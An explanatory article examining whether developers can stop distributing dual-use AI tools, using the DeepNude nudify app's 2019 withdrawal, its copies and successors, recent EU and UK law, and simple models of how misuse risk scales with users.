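# Release and withdrawal of dual-use AI tools: can a developer stop distribution once a tool is public?

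## What does it mean to release an AI tool and then withdraw it?

A developer releases an AI tool by making it available to people outside its team, and withdraws it by no longer offering it to anyone. Withdrawal is harder to define than release because software is easy to copy and copies keep working without the developer. A well-known case is DeepNude, a $50 program that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its anonymous developer took it off sale on 27 June 2019, a day after the news site Motherboard reported on it, and briefly explained why on Twitter.

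The statement by DeepNude's maker contains four claims. The Inquirer's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down* quotes the maker's fear of misuse "despite the safety measures adopted", meaning the watermarks that the program put on its images. The other three claims appear in CNN's *A terrifying app for making any woman appear naked was killed off*. The maker said that the probability of misuse would be too high if 500,000 people used the program (a hypothetical figure, not a count of users) and that some copies would "surely" spread on the web anyway. The maker also did not want to be the one selling them.

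These claims raise questions that are much the same for a company that publishes a language model for anyone to download. Does a mark on an image protect the person in it? Does a tool become more dangerous as more people use it? What does a withdrawal achieve if copies survive? If a developer promises to stop selling a tool, how much does that promise matter, and why should anyone believe it? The answers depend on what the developer released and on what "stop" means.

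### Dual use, and tools whose main use is the harm

The term "dual-use" first referred to technology with both civilian and military applications, but people now use it for anything with both acceptable and harmful uses. That wide sense includes a kitchen knife, so some writers on research ethics would keep the term for technologies whose misuse could do harm on a large scale. The wide sense is good enough for a developer thinking about withdrawal, because withdrawing any tool with acceptable uses takes something away from the people who used it well. If a tool has no acceptable use, the public loses nothing when it is withdrawn, and the only remaining question is whether withdrawal works.

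People often dispute which group a tool belongs to. DeepNude's maker called it entertainment. Cole (2019), in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*, also reports his defence that Photoshop could do the same after a few hours of tutorials, and that someone would eventually have built the app. The Photoshop comparison is a weak defence of the tool's purpose, because Photoshop has many other uses and DeepNude only made fake nudes from pictures of women. The comparison also leaves out friction, meaning the time, skill, money or risk it takes to get and use a tool. DeepNude reduced the few hours of learning to one click.

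The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a ban on systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban on putting such a system on the market covers systems intended to make this material. It also covers systems where the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

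The second branch matters because of how the law defines intended purpose. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider therefore has some control over the intended purpose, for example by labelling a system "for entertainment", but it is harder to claim control over what the system foreseeably does.

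The regulation's recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, also list what stays lawful, such as virtual try-on apps and medical simulations in which any exposed intimate parts appear with the depicted person's explicit consent. They seem to allow even a tool built to make realistic nudes, provided that its distribution includes a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. The lawmakers therefore focused on consent rather than the technical function itself, and a program like DeepNude had no means of checking consent.

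British descriptions of a similar offence differ in which tools they appear to cover. In its factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the UK government describes a crime of making, adapting or supplying a tool that "can generate or facilitate the generation of" purported intimate images. Kingsley Napley (2026), a law firm, describes the offence as one against suppliers of software "designed to strip clothes from images of real people". A general image generator might fit the first description, which concerns what a tool can do, but not the second, which concerns what it was designed for. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions came into force that June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces.

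A tool's purpose is sometimes clear. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that many downloadable deepfake models have tags or descriptions that signal an intent to make non-consensual intimate images, although the hosting sites' terms forbid it. The hard cases are general tools with weak safeguards. A nudify tool, which makes fake nudes of real people from ordinary photos, is a hard case only if it has a working check on consent.

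### Weights, program, server, account

Getting an image or answer from an AI tool can involve four things: weights, a program, a server and an account. The weights are the learned numbers that make the model work. Developers produce them by training, which means adjusting the numbers repeatedly using many examples. DeepNude's maker used more than 10,000 photos of naked women. Nobody needs the examples to run the model after training. The program is ordinary software that converts the user's photo or question into numbers, passes them through the weights and turns the result into an image or text. It may run on a server, which is a computer the developer owns or rents. The account identifies the user to the server, which can check it before doing any work.

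Anyone who has the weights and a program that can read them can run the model without the developer's server or an account. Training a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, but copying the finished file costs next to nothing. The law professor Danielle Citron told CNN that digital tools in general are cheap and easy to replicate "once they're in the wild".

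A tool can reach people in three ways, and they differ in which of these parts leave the developer's hands.

- A hosted tool runs on the developer's servers, and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (a channel through which other software sends requests). A chatbot on a phone is the everyday example. The icon sits on the phone, but the model does not.
- A downloadable tool runs on the user's own machine, program and weights together. A photo editor that still works on a plane with the wifi off is the familiar equivalent. DeepNude, sold for Windows and Linux, was a tool of this kind.
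- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model from January 2025, is an example. There need be no finished product around the weights: other people write programs for them, retrain them for new purposes and pass on the altered versions.

A downloadable tool and an open-weight model both put the weights on somebody else's computer. The maker of a downloadable tool also chooses the interface, the limits and any marks on the output, and most users use it unchanged. An open-weight developer releases the weights for others to build their own tools. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for releases with few restrictions on use, and note that most developers of open-weight models do not release the training code and data. The weights matter most to whether a developer can stop distribution,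 because they are what people need to run the model.

A developer can release the same model in more than one of these ways at once. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a paper on copyright, describes how Stability AI ran its image model Stable Diffusion inside DreamStudio, a web service, and also offered the model for direct download. If the company had closed DreamStudio, people who had downloaded the model could have kept using their copies.

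A developer can begin with a hosted tool and publish the weights later, but cannot undo that release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason. This view is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models and argues at length for their benefits, helped produce the framework.

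### Withdrawal, restriction, pause, removal

A developer with second thoughts about a tool has several options, and news reports tend to call all of them "pulling" it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options for companies that run their models behind an interface. Most of them are restrictions, which keep the tool on offer but limit who may use it or what it will do. The company can block certain users, admit only those on an approved list, cap the number of requests per hour, filter dangerous outputs, or forbid particular applications. Putting some or all functions behind a paywall is also a restriction, whatever the commercial motive.

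Withdrawal goes further because the developer stops offering the tool to anyone. O'Brien and colleagues call it "full market removal" and give two examples. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days because it made things up. They note that neither tool had been around long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and they worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw a tool when doing so would break their customers' products. They also list a step beyond withdrawal, decommissioning, in which the developer destroys the model. Without that step, the developer still has what it needs to bring the tool back.

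A pause is a withdrawal that the developer intends to reverse. The developer may set a date or a condition for the tool's return, such as approval by an independent reviewer. At first, a pause looks the same to outsiders as a permanent withdrawal, and the developer may not yet know which it will be. After a rush of visitors brought down DeepNude's server, a post on its Twitter account said the app would be back "in a few days". By the next afternoon, its maker had withdrawn it permanently.

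A third party that hosts a tool can remove it without the developer's agreement. Poynter (2019) reported that GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, announced it would delete copies of DeepNude's code from its platform under its own rules. However, a host can only remove copies from its own platform. A copy that someone other than the developer hosts elsewhere is called a mirror, and each mirror is controlled by its own host.

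European law distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it, which is useful outside Europe too. In the European Commission's list of definitions, "withdrawal" is any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. "Recall" means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it after it has reached its deployers, the organisations and professionals who use it. A carmaker withdraws a faulty model when it stops selling it, and recalls the model when it also takes back the cars already sold. Read literally, the definition of recall does not cover someone using a program at home, because the EU's AI Act does not count people as deployers when they use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Most of DeepNude's customers would have been such users.

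DeepNude's maker tried something like a recall. He offered buyers refunds, asked people with copies not to share them and withdrew everyone's right to use the program, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. That last, legal step did not disable the program, which the BBC noted would still work for anyone who had it.

### Three meanings of "stop"

When people ask whether a developer can stop a tool, they may have any of three outcomes in mind.

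- The developer no longer supplies the tool. It has closed the shop, and it sells no copies and issues no new versions.
- The tool can no longer be obtained. No one can get it from the developer, from a mirror or from an acquaintance with a copy.
- People no longer use it. Even those who already have a copy have given it up, or can no longer run it.

DeepNude's maker stopped distributing the tool within a day of the news story about it. In the same statement, he conceded that copies would still circulate, and he had no way to stop people from using them. If a tool is only available through the developer's server, shutting down that server stops people from both obtaining and using it, unless the weights have leaked.

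People may keep using a tool that is no longer distributed because they saved a copy, and they may ignore one that anyone can download. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is whether the parts of a system are available, from access, which is whether people can use them in practice. Access depends on having enough computing power, being able to operate the system, and whether it is useful once running. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A small image program that runs on a home computer doesn't have these barriers.

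This makes the second and third outcomes matters of degree. If a tool that once took a click to get now takes an evening of searching, people can still obtain it, but fewer will bother. Even if people stop using the tool, harm may not fall, because they may switch to another that does the same job, which economists call substitution.

The three outcomes also need different evidence. The developer's announcement and an empty website are enough to establish that supply has ended. Finding out whether people can still obtain the tool requires a search, and finding nothing doesn't prove that the tool is unavailable. Use is the hardest to establish. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that a company running a hosted tool can track its users and what they do, while downloadable systems are difficult to monitor for misuse. DeepNude's maker could have counted his sales, but he had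 no way to count the people still running the program a month later.

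## What happened after DeepNude was shut down?

DeepNude was on public sale for about four days in June 2019. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey by the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, reports that the DeepNude website opened on Sunday 23 June with a demonstration and the program to download. The free version put a large watermark over part of every image, while the $50 version put a small "fake" stamp in the corner instead.

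The press found DeepNude three days after its website opened. In Motherboard's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click*, the maker, who went by Alberto, said he had been studying AI for about two years. After failed start-ups and money problems, he had wondered whether he could earn anything from the algorithm. It isn't clear how many people were involved. Alberto presented himself as a lone programmer, but a post on the app's Twitter account mentioned "a small team", and CNN traced the website's registration to an organisation in Estonia that called itself DeepInstruction.

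### The last week of June

Accounts disagree about when DeepNude first came out. The Next Web's *This repulsive app generates nudes from photos of clothed women* (2019) gives March. *Deepfake app DeepNude shuts down after going viral*, from the news agency IANS, reports that the app had been on sale for a few months and quotes the maker's closing statement that he created the project "a few months ago". Mic's *An app that makes deepfake nudes was shut down by its creator* could reconcile the dates, as it reports that DeepNude first appeared online months earlier but had no public app until 23 June.

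That is probably right, but it doesn't explain why the maker also says in the statement that he thought he was making "a few sales every month". The program had been on sale for only four days, so either he had sold some copies privately or he was describing the sales he expected. If he had sold copies privately, some buyers already had the program before anyone objected.

CNN and a later Motherboard story date the exposure of DeepNude to Wednesday 26 June, while Ajder and colleagues date the article to 27 June. The difference may be because they cite the British edition of the site.

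A rush of visitors brought the website down, and the Twitter account said the team needed to reinforce the servers, fix some bugs and "catch our breath". By 3:03 p.m. New York time on Thursday, Motherboard had added a note to its article saying that the maker had taken the app down. His statement cited the fear of misuse, but also said he had "greatly underestimated" demand and had never thought he would be unable to control the traffic. He added that the app was "not that great" and only worked with particular photos.

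The website was already failing when its maker decided to close it for good, and later accounts sometimes treat the crash and the closure as one event. In Jezebel's *Deepfake porn is getting easier and easier to make*, a researcher who studied DeepNude's successors says DeepNude went down because of the traffic. The crash may have kept more people from getting an original copy than the closure did, because most of the interest came in the hours when the server was overloaded.

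### How many people got a copy?

There is no reliable count of DeepNude's audience. Ajder and colleagues give 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users for June, and think most of that activity fell in the 24 hours around the app's exposure. According to their appendix, the figures come from the makers' own advertisement when they later put DeepNude up for sale. As sellers, the makers had an incentive to make the audience look large.

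The phrase "active users" is also ambiguous. In website statistics it usually means people who visited the site, whether or not they ran a program. If it means that here, fewer than 100,000 people visited the site in June, averaging between five and six visits each, and only some of them downloaded a copy.

Later accounts repeated these figures as download counts. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020) reports 95,000 downloads, where an earlier survey by the same research group had reported active users. *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI*, an item in the newsletter The Batch, puts the downloads at more than 500,000. The maker's statement mentions 500,000 only as a hypothetical, and he may have been thinking of his visitor count when he wrote it. There is no good evidence that DeepNude ever had half a million users.

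### What the maker switched off, and why copies still ran

The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2 July 2019) is the most useful account of the shutdown because it covers how the program worked. The maker took down the website and stopped new downloads and activations. Activation was presumably the step that unlocked a paid copy. He also deactivated the Amazon online storage that held the trained model.

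Closing the storage had the best chance of disabling copies that people already had. The program that users first downloaded was fairly small, about 155 megabytes according to The Next Web, and did not include the model. After installation it fetched the model once, as three files totalling 2.1 gigabytes, and from then on it ran on the user's own machine without a connection. (The Next Web describes the 2.1 gigabytes as files for the program's libraries, meaning supporting software, but The Register identifies them as the model.)

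Closing the storage would therefore have prevented people who had installed the program from downloading the model, but it had no effect on those who already had both.

Even the stranded users could get the program working again, because the packages on file-sharing networks included the model. The maker could control access through its storage only until one person with a complete copy shared it. The program slightly altered the model's data before using it, which The Register thought was probably meant to stop other software from running the model. This might slow down a competitor who took only the model, but it made no difference to people who shared the model and the program together.

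After the shutdown, the maker could rely only on the website's terms of use to stop distribution. His statement said that downloading the software from anyone else would breach those terms, but the website was already offline, and he was anonymous and unlikely to sue. The campaign group CCRI wrote on Twitter that it wished there were a way "to disable all the versions out there", according to AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019), but the maker had not built one.

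### Copies, rebuilt versions and new services

By 2 July, five days after the withdrawal, hundreds of people were sharing cracked copies of the $50 version, which ran without payment. The Register reported that some contained malware. Programmers had also fixed bugs in the software, which was known for crashing, so some copies were more dependable than the product the maker had withdrawn. They had also removed the stamp that marked images as fake, which he had called a safety measure.

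People also gathered to trade the program on Discord, a chat platform where users set up groups called servers. On Monday 1 July Discord banned a server whose organisers were asking for $20 a copy. Motherboard's *Discord Just Banned a Server Selling DeepNude* reports that the organisers planned to open a new website instead. The Register then found the same sales message on another server with thousands of members, and came across one with more than 20,000. That last figure counts people who joined a chat group, though it is often used to measure how far DeepNude spread after the shutdown. Some members already had the program, some never got it, and some may only have been curious.

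Other programmers studied how DeepNude worked, wrote their own versions from scratch and published the code on GitHub. Thalen (2019) says in *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos* that people then downloaded these versions. Even if DeepNude's maker had recalled every copy of his own program, these versions would have remained.

GitHub had removed several of these projects by 9 July, according to Cisco's blog post *DeepNude is back*, updated that day. GitHub told Motherboard that it investigates reports of abuse but does not proactively monitor what its users post, so code could stay up until someone complained. Poynter found code still available on a popular hosting site on 15 July. A day later, Alptraum (2019) wrote in *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn't the Software* that open-source copies had resurfaced on GitHub in recent days.

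Harin (2019), in the MobyGeek article *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women*, says that DeepNude's creator ran one of the projects GitHub removed. Motherboard's account of the removal doesn't mention this and describes at least one of the projects as a knock-off. If Harin is right, the creator was giving away the code within two weeks of promising no further versions, but a single article on a minor site is weak evidence for that.

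The effects on the people in the photos are harder to trace than the copies of the software. Poynter retold the story of Rose, a 27-year-old woman in Singapore who found a photo of herself in a sex forum, altered so that she appeared naked instead of clothed. Poynter connects the image to DeepNude, but it is not possible to tell from a forum picture which program made it or when. It could have come from an original copy, a cracked one or a different program.

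By the end of that summer, Ajder and colleagues had also found two new websites selling what they claimed was an improved DeepNude. They charged from $1 for a photo, a fiftieth of the original price, to $20 for a month of unlimited use. The original was a downloadable program, but the new tools were hosted online, so customers no longer had to install anything or own a suitable computer. Hosting also made the new services easier to shut down than copies of the original program, provided someone could find and compel their operators.

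### The sale

Three weeks after announcing that he didn't want to make money this way, the maker offered DeepNude for sale on an online marketplace for businesses. An anonymous buyer paid $30,000 for it.

The details of the sale are uncertain. In their 2019 survey, Ajder and colleagues date the offer to 19 July, but in the appendix they report taking their figures from the listing on 18 July, so one of the dates must be wrong. The 2020 report dates the sale itself to 19 July, treats $30,000 as the price paid, and describes the item sold as "the DeepNude licence". The listing has since disappeared, so it is hard to tell whether the buyer paid the full price, or whether they received the code, the model, the name or all of these. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) also mentions the sale, but it is a news report on the same Deeptrace survey and adds no independent confirmation.

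Ajder and colleagues suggest that the makers had probably recognised the app's business potential. This is a guess about motive, but it fits what Alberto had told Motherboard about his finances. The sale affects how far to trust a developer who promises to stop. It also passed the tool to a buyer who, as far as anyone knows, had made no such promise.

### The Telegram bot

A successor that reached far more people was already running when the sale took place. It launched on 11 July 2019, two weeks after the withdrawal, as a bot (an automated account that people can message) on the messaging service Telegram. Users sent it a photo of a woman and received a fake nude in return.

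Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, concluded in an October 2020 report that the bot's core was "likely" an open-source version of DeepNude. The researcher who discovered the bot told Jezebel that it was a "Frankenstein mutation" of the 2019 tool. The bot therefore probably derives from DeepNude, though the investigators inferred this and the bot's operator did not confirm it.

The bot was free, but it watermarked images unless the user paid for credits, which started at about $1.50. It ran entirely on outside servers, so it worked on a phone. Giorgio Patrini, Sensity's chief executive, told The Verge that the underlying software was already available online, but that using it took programming skill, which the bot did not require.

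By the end of July 2020, people had publicly shared 104,852 of the bot's images in its two most active channels. The summary of Sensity's 2020 report gives this as the number of women targeted, but one woman may appear in several images. The investigators also thought the true number of targets was probably much higher, because they could not see images that users kept or sent privately. New Zealand's Classification Office says the bot made images of more than 680,000 women, but that figure does not appear in Sensity's report. The safest statement is that the bot produced at least 104,852 images in about a year.

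The seven channels around the bot had 103,585 members in total, though many people probably belonged to more than one channel. The central channel had 45,615 members, up from none in June 2019. The investigators had these membership figures but no direct count of the people who used the bot.

The choice of victims also seems to have changed. In the 2019 survey, 99% of the women in deepfake videos on the leading pornographic sites worked in entertainment. In a poll of the bot's users, 70% said they targeted private individuals and 16% named celebrities. A poll in a channel for enthusiasts is weak evidence, and videos and still images attract different users. However, the shared images that the investigators examined largely fit the poll, since most of the originals appeared to come from social media pages or private messages. A few seemed to show girls under 18.

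Sensity sent its findings to law enforcement, Telegram and the Russian social network VK, where users had advertised the bot. Neither company had replied when the report came out. Patrini later updated the online summary, Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020), to add that Italy's data protection authority had opened an investigation into Telegram.

### Supply, availability and use

The maker quickly stopped supplying DeepNude himself. This lasted three weeks, until he sold it to someone else, or less time if Harin's claim is correct.

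Anyone determined to get DeepNude could still do so after the shutdown, but the effort required first rose and then fell. In the first days of July, users had to find a copy and risk malware, which must have put some people off. By the middle of the month there was a bot that worked on a phone, and by the end of the summer there were websites charging $1 a photo. For some people, a fake nude was soon easier to get than it had been while DeepNude was on sale. This was less true for English speakers, at least at first, because 70% of the bot's users who answered a poll on location were in Russia or other former Soviet countries.

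Nobody measured how many images people made with the original program in June, so there is nothing to compare with the bot's 104,852. The total might have been higher if the maker had kept selling, improving and advertising his app, or it might have been about the same.

The DeepNude case alone cannot settle whether a developer can stop distribution, partly because the same news story caused both the withdrawal and the rush of demand. If fewer people had heard of DeepNude, fewer would have made copies, whether or not the developer withdrew it. The case also cannot show whether he was right to tell Motherboard that somebody else would have built such an app within a year. The bot is weak support for his claim because it probably ran on a version of his own software. The claim is more plausible given that he had started from a method that Berkeley researchers published in 2017, and that, as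 The Register noted, a Brazilian group had already built a model that put clothes onto pictures of naked women.

People remember DeepNude because it was in the news and copies of it spread. If a developer quietly withdrew a similar tool after a dozen downloads and nobody shared it, neither journalists nor security companies would write about it. The well-known cases therefore probably make withdrawal look less effective than it is.

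## How does the number of users change the risk?

The maker of DeepNude claimed that misuse becomes too probable at 500,000 users. Testing that claim requires the number of people who use the tool (N) and the share of them who use it harmfully in a given period (the misuse rate, p).

### Two formulas

Multiplying the two gives the average number of misusers to expect:

expected misusers = N × p

The chance that anyone at all misuses the tool takes one more step. A single user refrains with probability 1 − p. If all users have the same p and decide independently, the chance that every one of them refrains is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. Whatever remains is the chance that at least one of them does not:

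chance of at least one misuser = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table applies both formulas to two made-up misuse rates. The middle row uses 95,464 as a convenient smaller number of users. DeepNude's makers gave this figure for their active users in June 2019, but it is doubtful.

| Users (N) | Expected misusers if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one | Expected misusers if p is 1 in 10 million | Chance of at least one |
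|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 95,464 | 9.5 | over 99.9% | 0.0095 | 0.95% |
| 500,000 | 50 | over 99.9% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

If one user in 10,000 misuses the tool, the probability of at least one misuse passes 50% at about 7,000 users and 95% at about 30,000. Some misuse is already nearly certain with 95,464 users, so the probability could hardly rise with 500,000, and the maker's sentence, read literally, is wrong at that rate. The extra 400,000 users would add about forty misusers, along with the people in their photos.

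The decision to stop can be read more kindly, since the maker had expected only a few sales a month. At the same misuse rate, the chance of any misuse is only about 1% with a hundred customers but nearly 100% with half a million. That would be a decent reason to stop, provided that the misuse rate really was so low.

If one user in 10 million misuses the tool, the chance of any misuse is about 1% with 100,000 users and 5% with 500,000. This chance almost equals the number of users times the probability that each one misuses the tool, as long as that product is well below 1, so five times as many users means roughly five times the chance.

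More users mean more victims of common harms, such as fake nudes, and a higher chance of rare, grave harms, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with a language model's help. If a developer's decision cuts the number of users by four-fifths, it prevents about four-fifths of the common harm, and some people benefit immediately. It also cuts the odds of the rare harm by about four-fifths, but the attack most likely would not have happened anyway, and nobody will be able to identify an attack that the decision prevented.

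Longer use adds to the total risk much as extra users do. If p is a monthly rate, 95,464 people using a tool for a little over five months create the same total risk as 500,000 people using it for one. Closing a hosted tool stops this risk from accumulating, but with a downloadable tool it continues to accumulate for as long as people use their copies.

For rare harms, uncertainty about the misuse rate p can matter more than the number of users. If a developer cannot tell whether p is 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million, the chance of at least one misuse among 500,000 users could be 39% or 0.5%. Finding no misuse in an early release doesn't prove that the rate is negligible. Suppose a developer releases a tool to 100,000 people, could detect every misuse, and finds none. A tool with a misuse rate of 3 in 100,000 would still have about a 5% chance of producing no cases in that trial, so by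 the usual statistical standard the trial cannot rule that rate out. At that rate, 10 million users would include about 300 misusers.

### When the intended use is the harm

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and president of the campaign group CCRI, rejected the maker's reasoning as soon as he published it. She was glad that he had closed the app, AFP reported, but wrote that "this reasoning makes no sense", because the app's "INTENDED USE" was to indulge predatory sexual fantasies. In the formulas, her view amounts to a p close to 1. If nine users in ten misuse a tool, the chance of misuse is 90% with one customer and 99% with two, and ten customers include nine misusers on average. At that rate no user base is small enough to be safe, so the maker would have had to stop before selling the first copy.

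The first formula still holds under her objection, since a thousand customers do more damage than ten. But if she is right, there was never a safe level for the maker to exceed.

The maker and Franks probably differ mostly because they define "misuse" differently. The maker counted watermarks as a safety measure, and a watermark helps mainly when someone tries to pass off a fake as a real photo. He seems to have had that kind of deception in mind, and to have seen private use as the entertainment he was selling. Franks considers making the picture without the woman's consent a harm in itself. The same thousand customers could have a misuse rate of 1 in 100 by his definition and 9 in 10 by hers. British law has moved towards her definition. Recent legislation covers making such images as well as sharing them, according to *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic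 Dialogue, a London-based research group that studies online harms.

The best reply to Franks is that some people use these tools on themselves. Steel (2026) surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025 for *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*. Making a nudified image of oneself was the most common activity, and 55% said they had done it at least once. If that is roughly right, p for nudify tools as a group is below 1.

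It is weak support for the tools, though. US law generally prohibits sexual images of minors, even ones they make of themselves. The figure also looks high compared with the research on ordinary sexting that Steel cites, in which about 15% of young people had sent a sexual image. The tools' marketing weakens the support further. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found sites promising to undress "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends", with sample pictures mostly of women.

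Franks's conclusion holds even at a much lower rate of misuse than she implied. If only half of users misuse a tool, there is still a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten customers will.

Her argument doesn't apply to tools with many ordinary uses, where p may be tiny, but those tools can still do more damage in total. If one in 10,000 of a photo editor's 100 million users makes a fake nude of somebody, the editor has 10,000 misusers. If nine in ten of a nudify tool's 300 customers do so, it has 270. The nudify tool is harder to justify, but the editor's developer is responsible for more victims.

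### Users are not alike

Both formulas treat users as interchangeable. The formula N × p still holds without that assumption if p is the average across all users, but that average changes as the number of users grows.

Suppose a tool's first 1,000 users misuse it at a rate of 1 in 100, and the next 499,000 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The early group contains 10 misusers and the late group about 50. A developer who stopped distribution after the first 1,000 users would have kept out 99.8% of the users but only five-sixths of the misusers. If the rates were swapped, the early group would contain hardly any misusers and the late group nearly 5,000, so stopping early would have kept out almost all the misusers.

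Which pattern is more realistic probably depends on the tool. Someone who seeks out a nudify tool in its first week is likely to have a specific use in mind, while many who come after a news story are only curious. By contrast, the first users of a general image model tend to be hobbyists and researchers, and people with a grudge against a classmate arrive later, once it is easy to use.

Some evidence suggests that easier tools bring in users who target different people. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make fake sexual images. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 such images and videos, of which 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. They attribute this partly to technology, since early face-swapping took skill and many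 photos of the target, whereas newer tools can work from a single photo.

Part of the gap exists because the earlier work centred on a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets, while the 4chan board has no such rule. The classifier that separated celebrities from everyone else was also only 88% accurate in a check of 100 images. Still, the result agrees with the 2020 poll in which most users of the Telegram bot said they targeted private individuals.

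Users also differ in how much they do. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied model variants that reproduce a particular person's appearance. A variant is usually a small add-on file that adjusts a general image model, and anyone can download it and run it at home. On one large model-sharing site, they found 34,439 variants tagged "celebrity", from 2,804 uploaders. One person had uploaded 975 of them. Nearly half of the uploaders had contributed just one each, which together made up about 4% of the total.

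The 4chan study found a similar imbalance, with a small core of producers, the most prolific of whom made 780 items in the 41 days. The busiest person accounts for only about 3% of the total in each study. But an average doesn't show how much depends on whether a few dozen committed people take part.

The number of victims can be written as N × p × v, where N is the number of users, p is the share who misuse the tool, and v is the average number of people each misuser targets. A few heavy users can raise v greatly without noticeably changing N.

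On the 4chan board, people can also cause harm with a tool without using it themselves. Typically one person posts a photo with a request, and another, whom regulars admiringly call a "wizard", makes the image and posts it in reply. One person with a copy of the tool can fill requests from hundreds of people, so limiting a downloadable tool to a few users does not prevent others from causing harm with it.

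Users also influence one another, whereas the second formula assumes they decide independently. On the board, Cui and colleagues found that active producers attract more requests and help others learn to make images. When people copy one another, cases of misuse cluster in time. The chance of at least one case in a given month is then lower than the formula gives, but a bad month has many cases. Something like this happened with Grok, the chatbot built into X. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted over 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, and most came between the end of December and 11 January, when press attention peaked.

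### Scale draws attention, but unevenly

A tool with more users is also harder to ignore, although DeepNude drew press coverage before it drew a large audience. Some laws tie scrutiny to the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch explains in *Stop nudifying deepfakes*.

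No nudify site in the institute's 2026 survey comes close to that. The largest had a little over 9 million visitors a month worldwide. AlgorithmWatch therefore targets the big services where people advertise or find these tools, such as X, Instagram and the app stores. The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent has no user threshold. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to the Hungarian news site 444.hu.

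Attention also depends more on victims' fame than on their number. In the 4chan data, the 50 most targeted celebrities account for 38% of celebrity material, and images of one celebrity turned up in 38 separate threads. Images of private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared. Each private person appears in only a few items and may never learn of them, so the number of victims can grow a great deal without anyone outside the threads hearing of a case. A developer who waits for complaints before judging the misuse rate will underestimate it.

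### Visits, downloads, images and victims

The most quoted measure of the nudify market comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which counted 181 websites that together averaged more than 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Its researchers searched for sites where a user can upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexualised image or video, then checked each site by hand.

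The traffic figures are estimates from a statistical model run by the company SimilarWeb, which had no data for 21 of the sites. The list leaves out tools that a search would not find, but it includes face-swapping and photo-editing sites that people also visit for other reasons. Unique visitors are counted separately for each site, so a person who tried five sites may appear five times in the total.

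The ten busiest sites had 161 million visits over three months, or about 54 million a month. That is more than the number of monthly visitors to all the sites on the list, so the same people were coming back. Just over half of those visits came directly rather than through a search or a link, which also suggests regular users.

Comparing totals from different years is even riskier. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted more than 24 million unique visitors in a month to 34 providers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* reported almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The 2026 list is more than five times as long, so the apparent dip and then doubling across the three totals may not reflect a real change in use.

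Traffic to the busiest site is a better measure of growth, because counting more small sites does not inflate it. That site had almost 4 million visits in May 2025 and over 9 million monthly visitors in the later survey. This suggests real growth, although the two surveys may have measured traffic differently.

Downloads are the natural measure for open models. The 34,439 variants that Hawkins and colleagues found had 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. That averages more than 430 each, but the hundred most popular account for nearly a tenth of the total. Unlike a visit to a website, a download leaves the person with a working copy. The number of downloads still differs from the number of users, because one person may collect hundreds of variants or download the same file twice, and another may never open it.

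A download doesn't show what the person made with the model. Only 14.5% of the variants carried the tag "sexy", but that probably understates how many were intended for sexual images, since the site's rules give uploaders a reason to be discreet. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons. They point out that platform data cannot show how many sexual images people produce, because the models run on private machines.

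One of the two model-sharing sites in the study gives lifetime downloads, while the other gives only the past month's, so adding or comparing the two figures would be meaningless.

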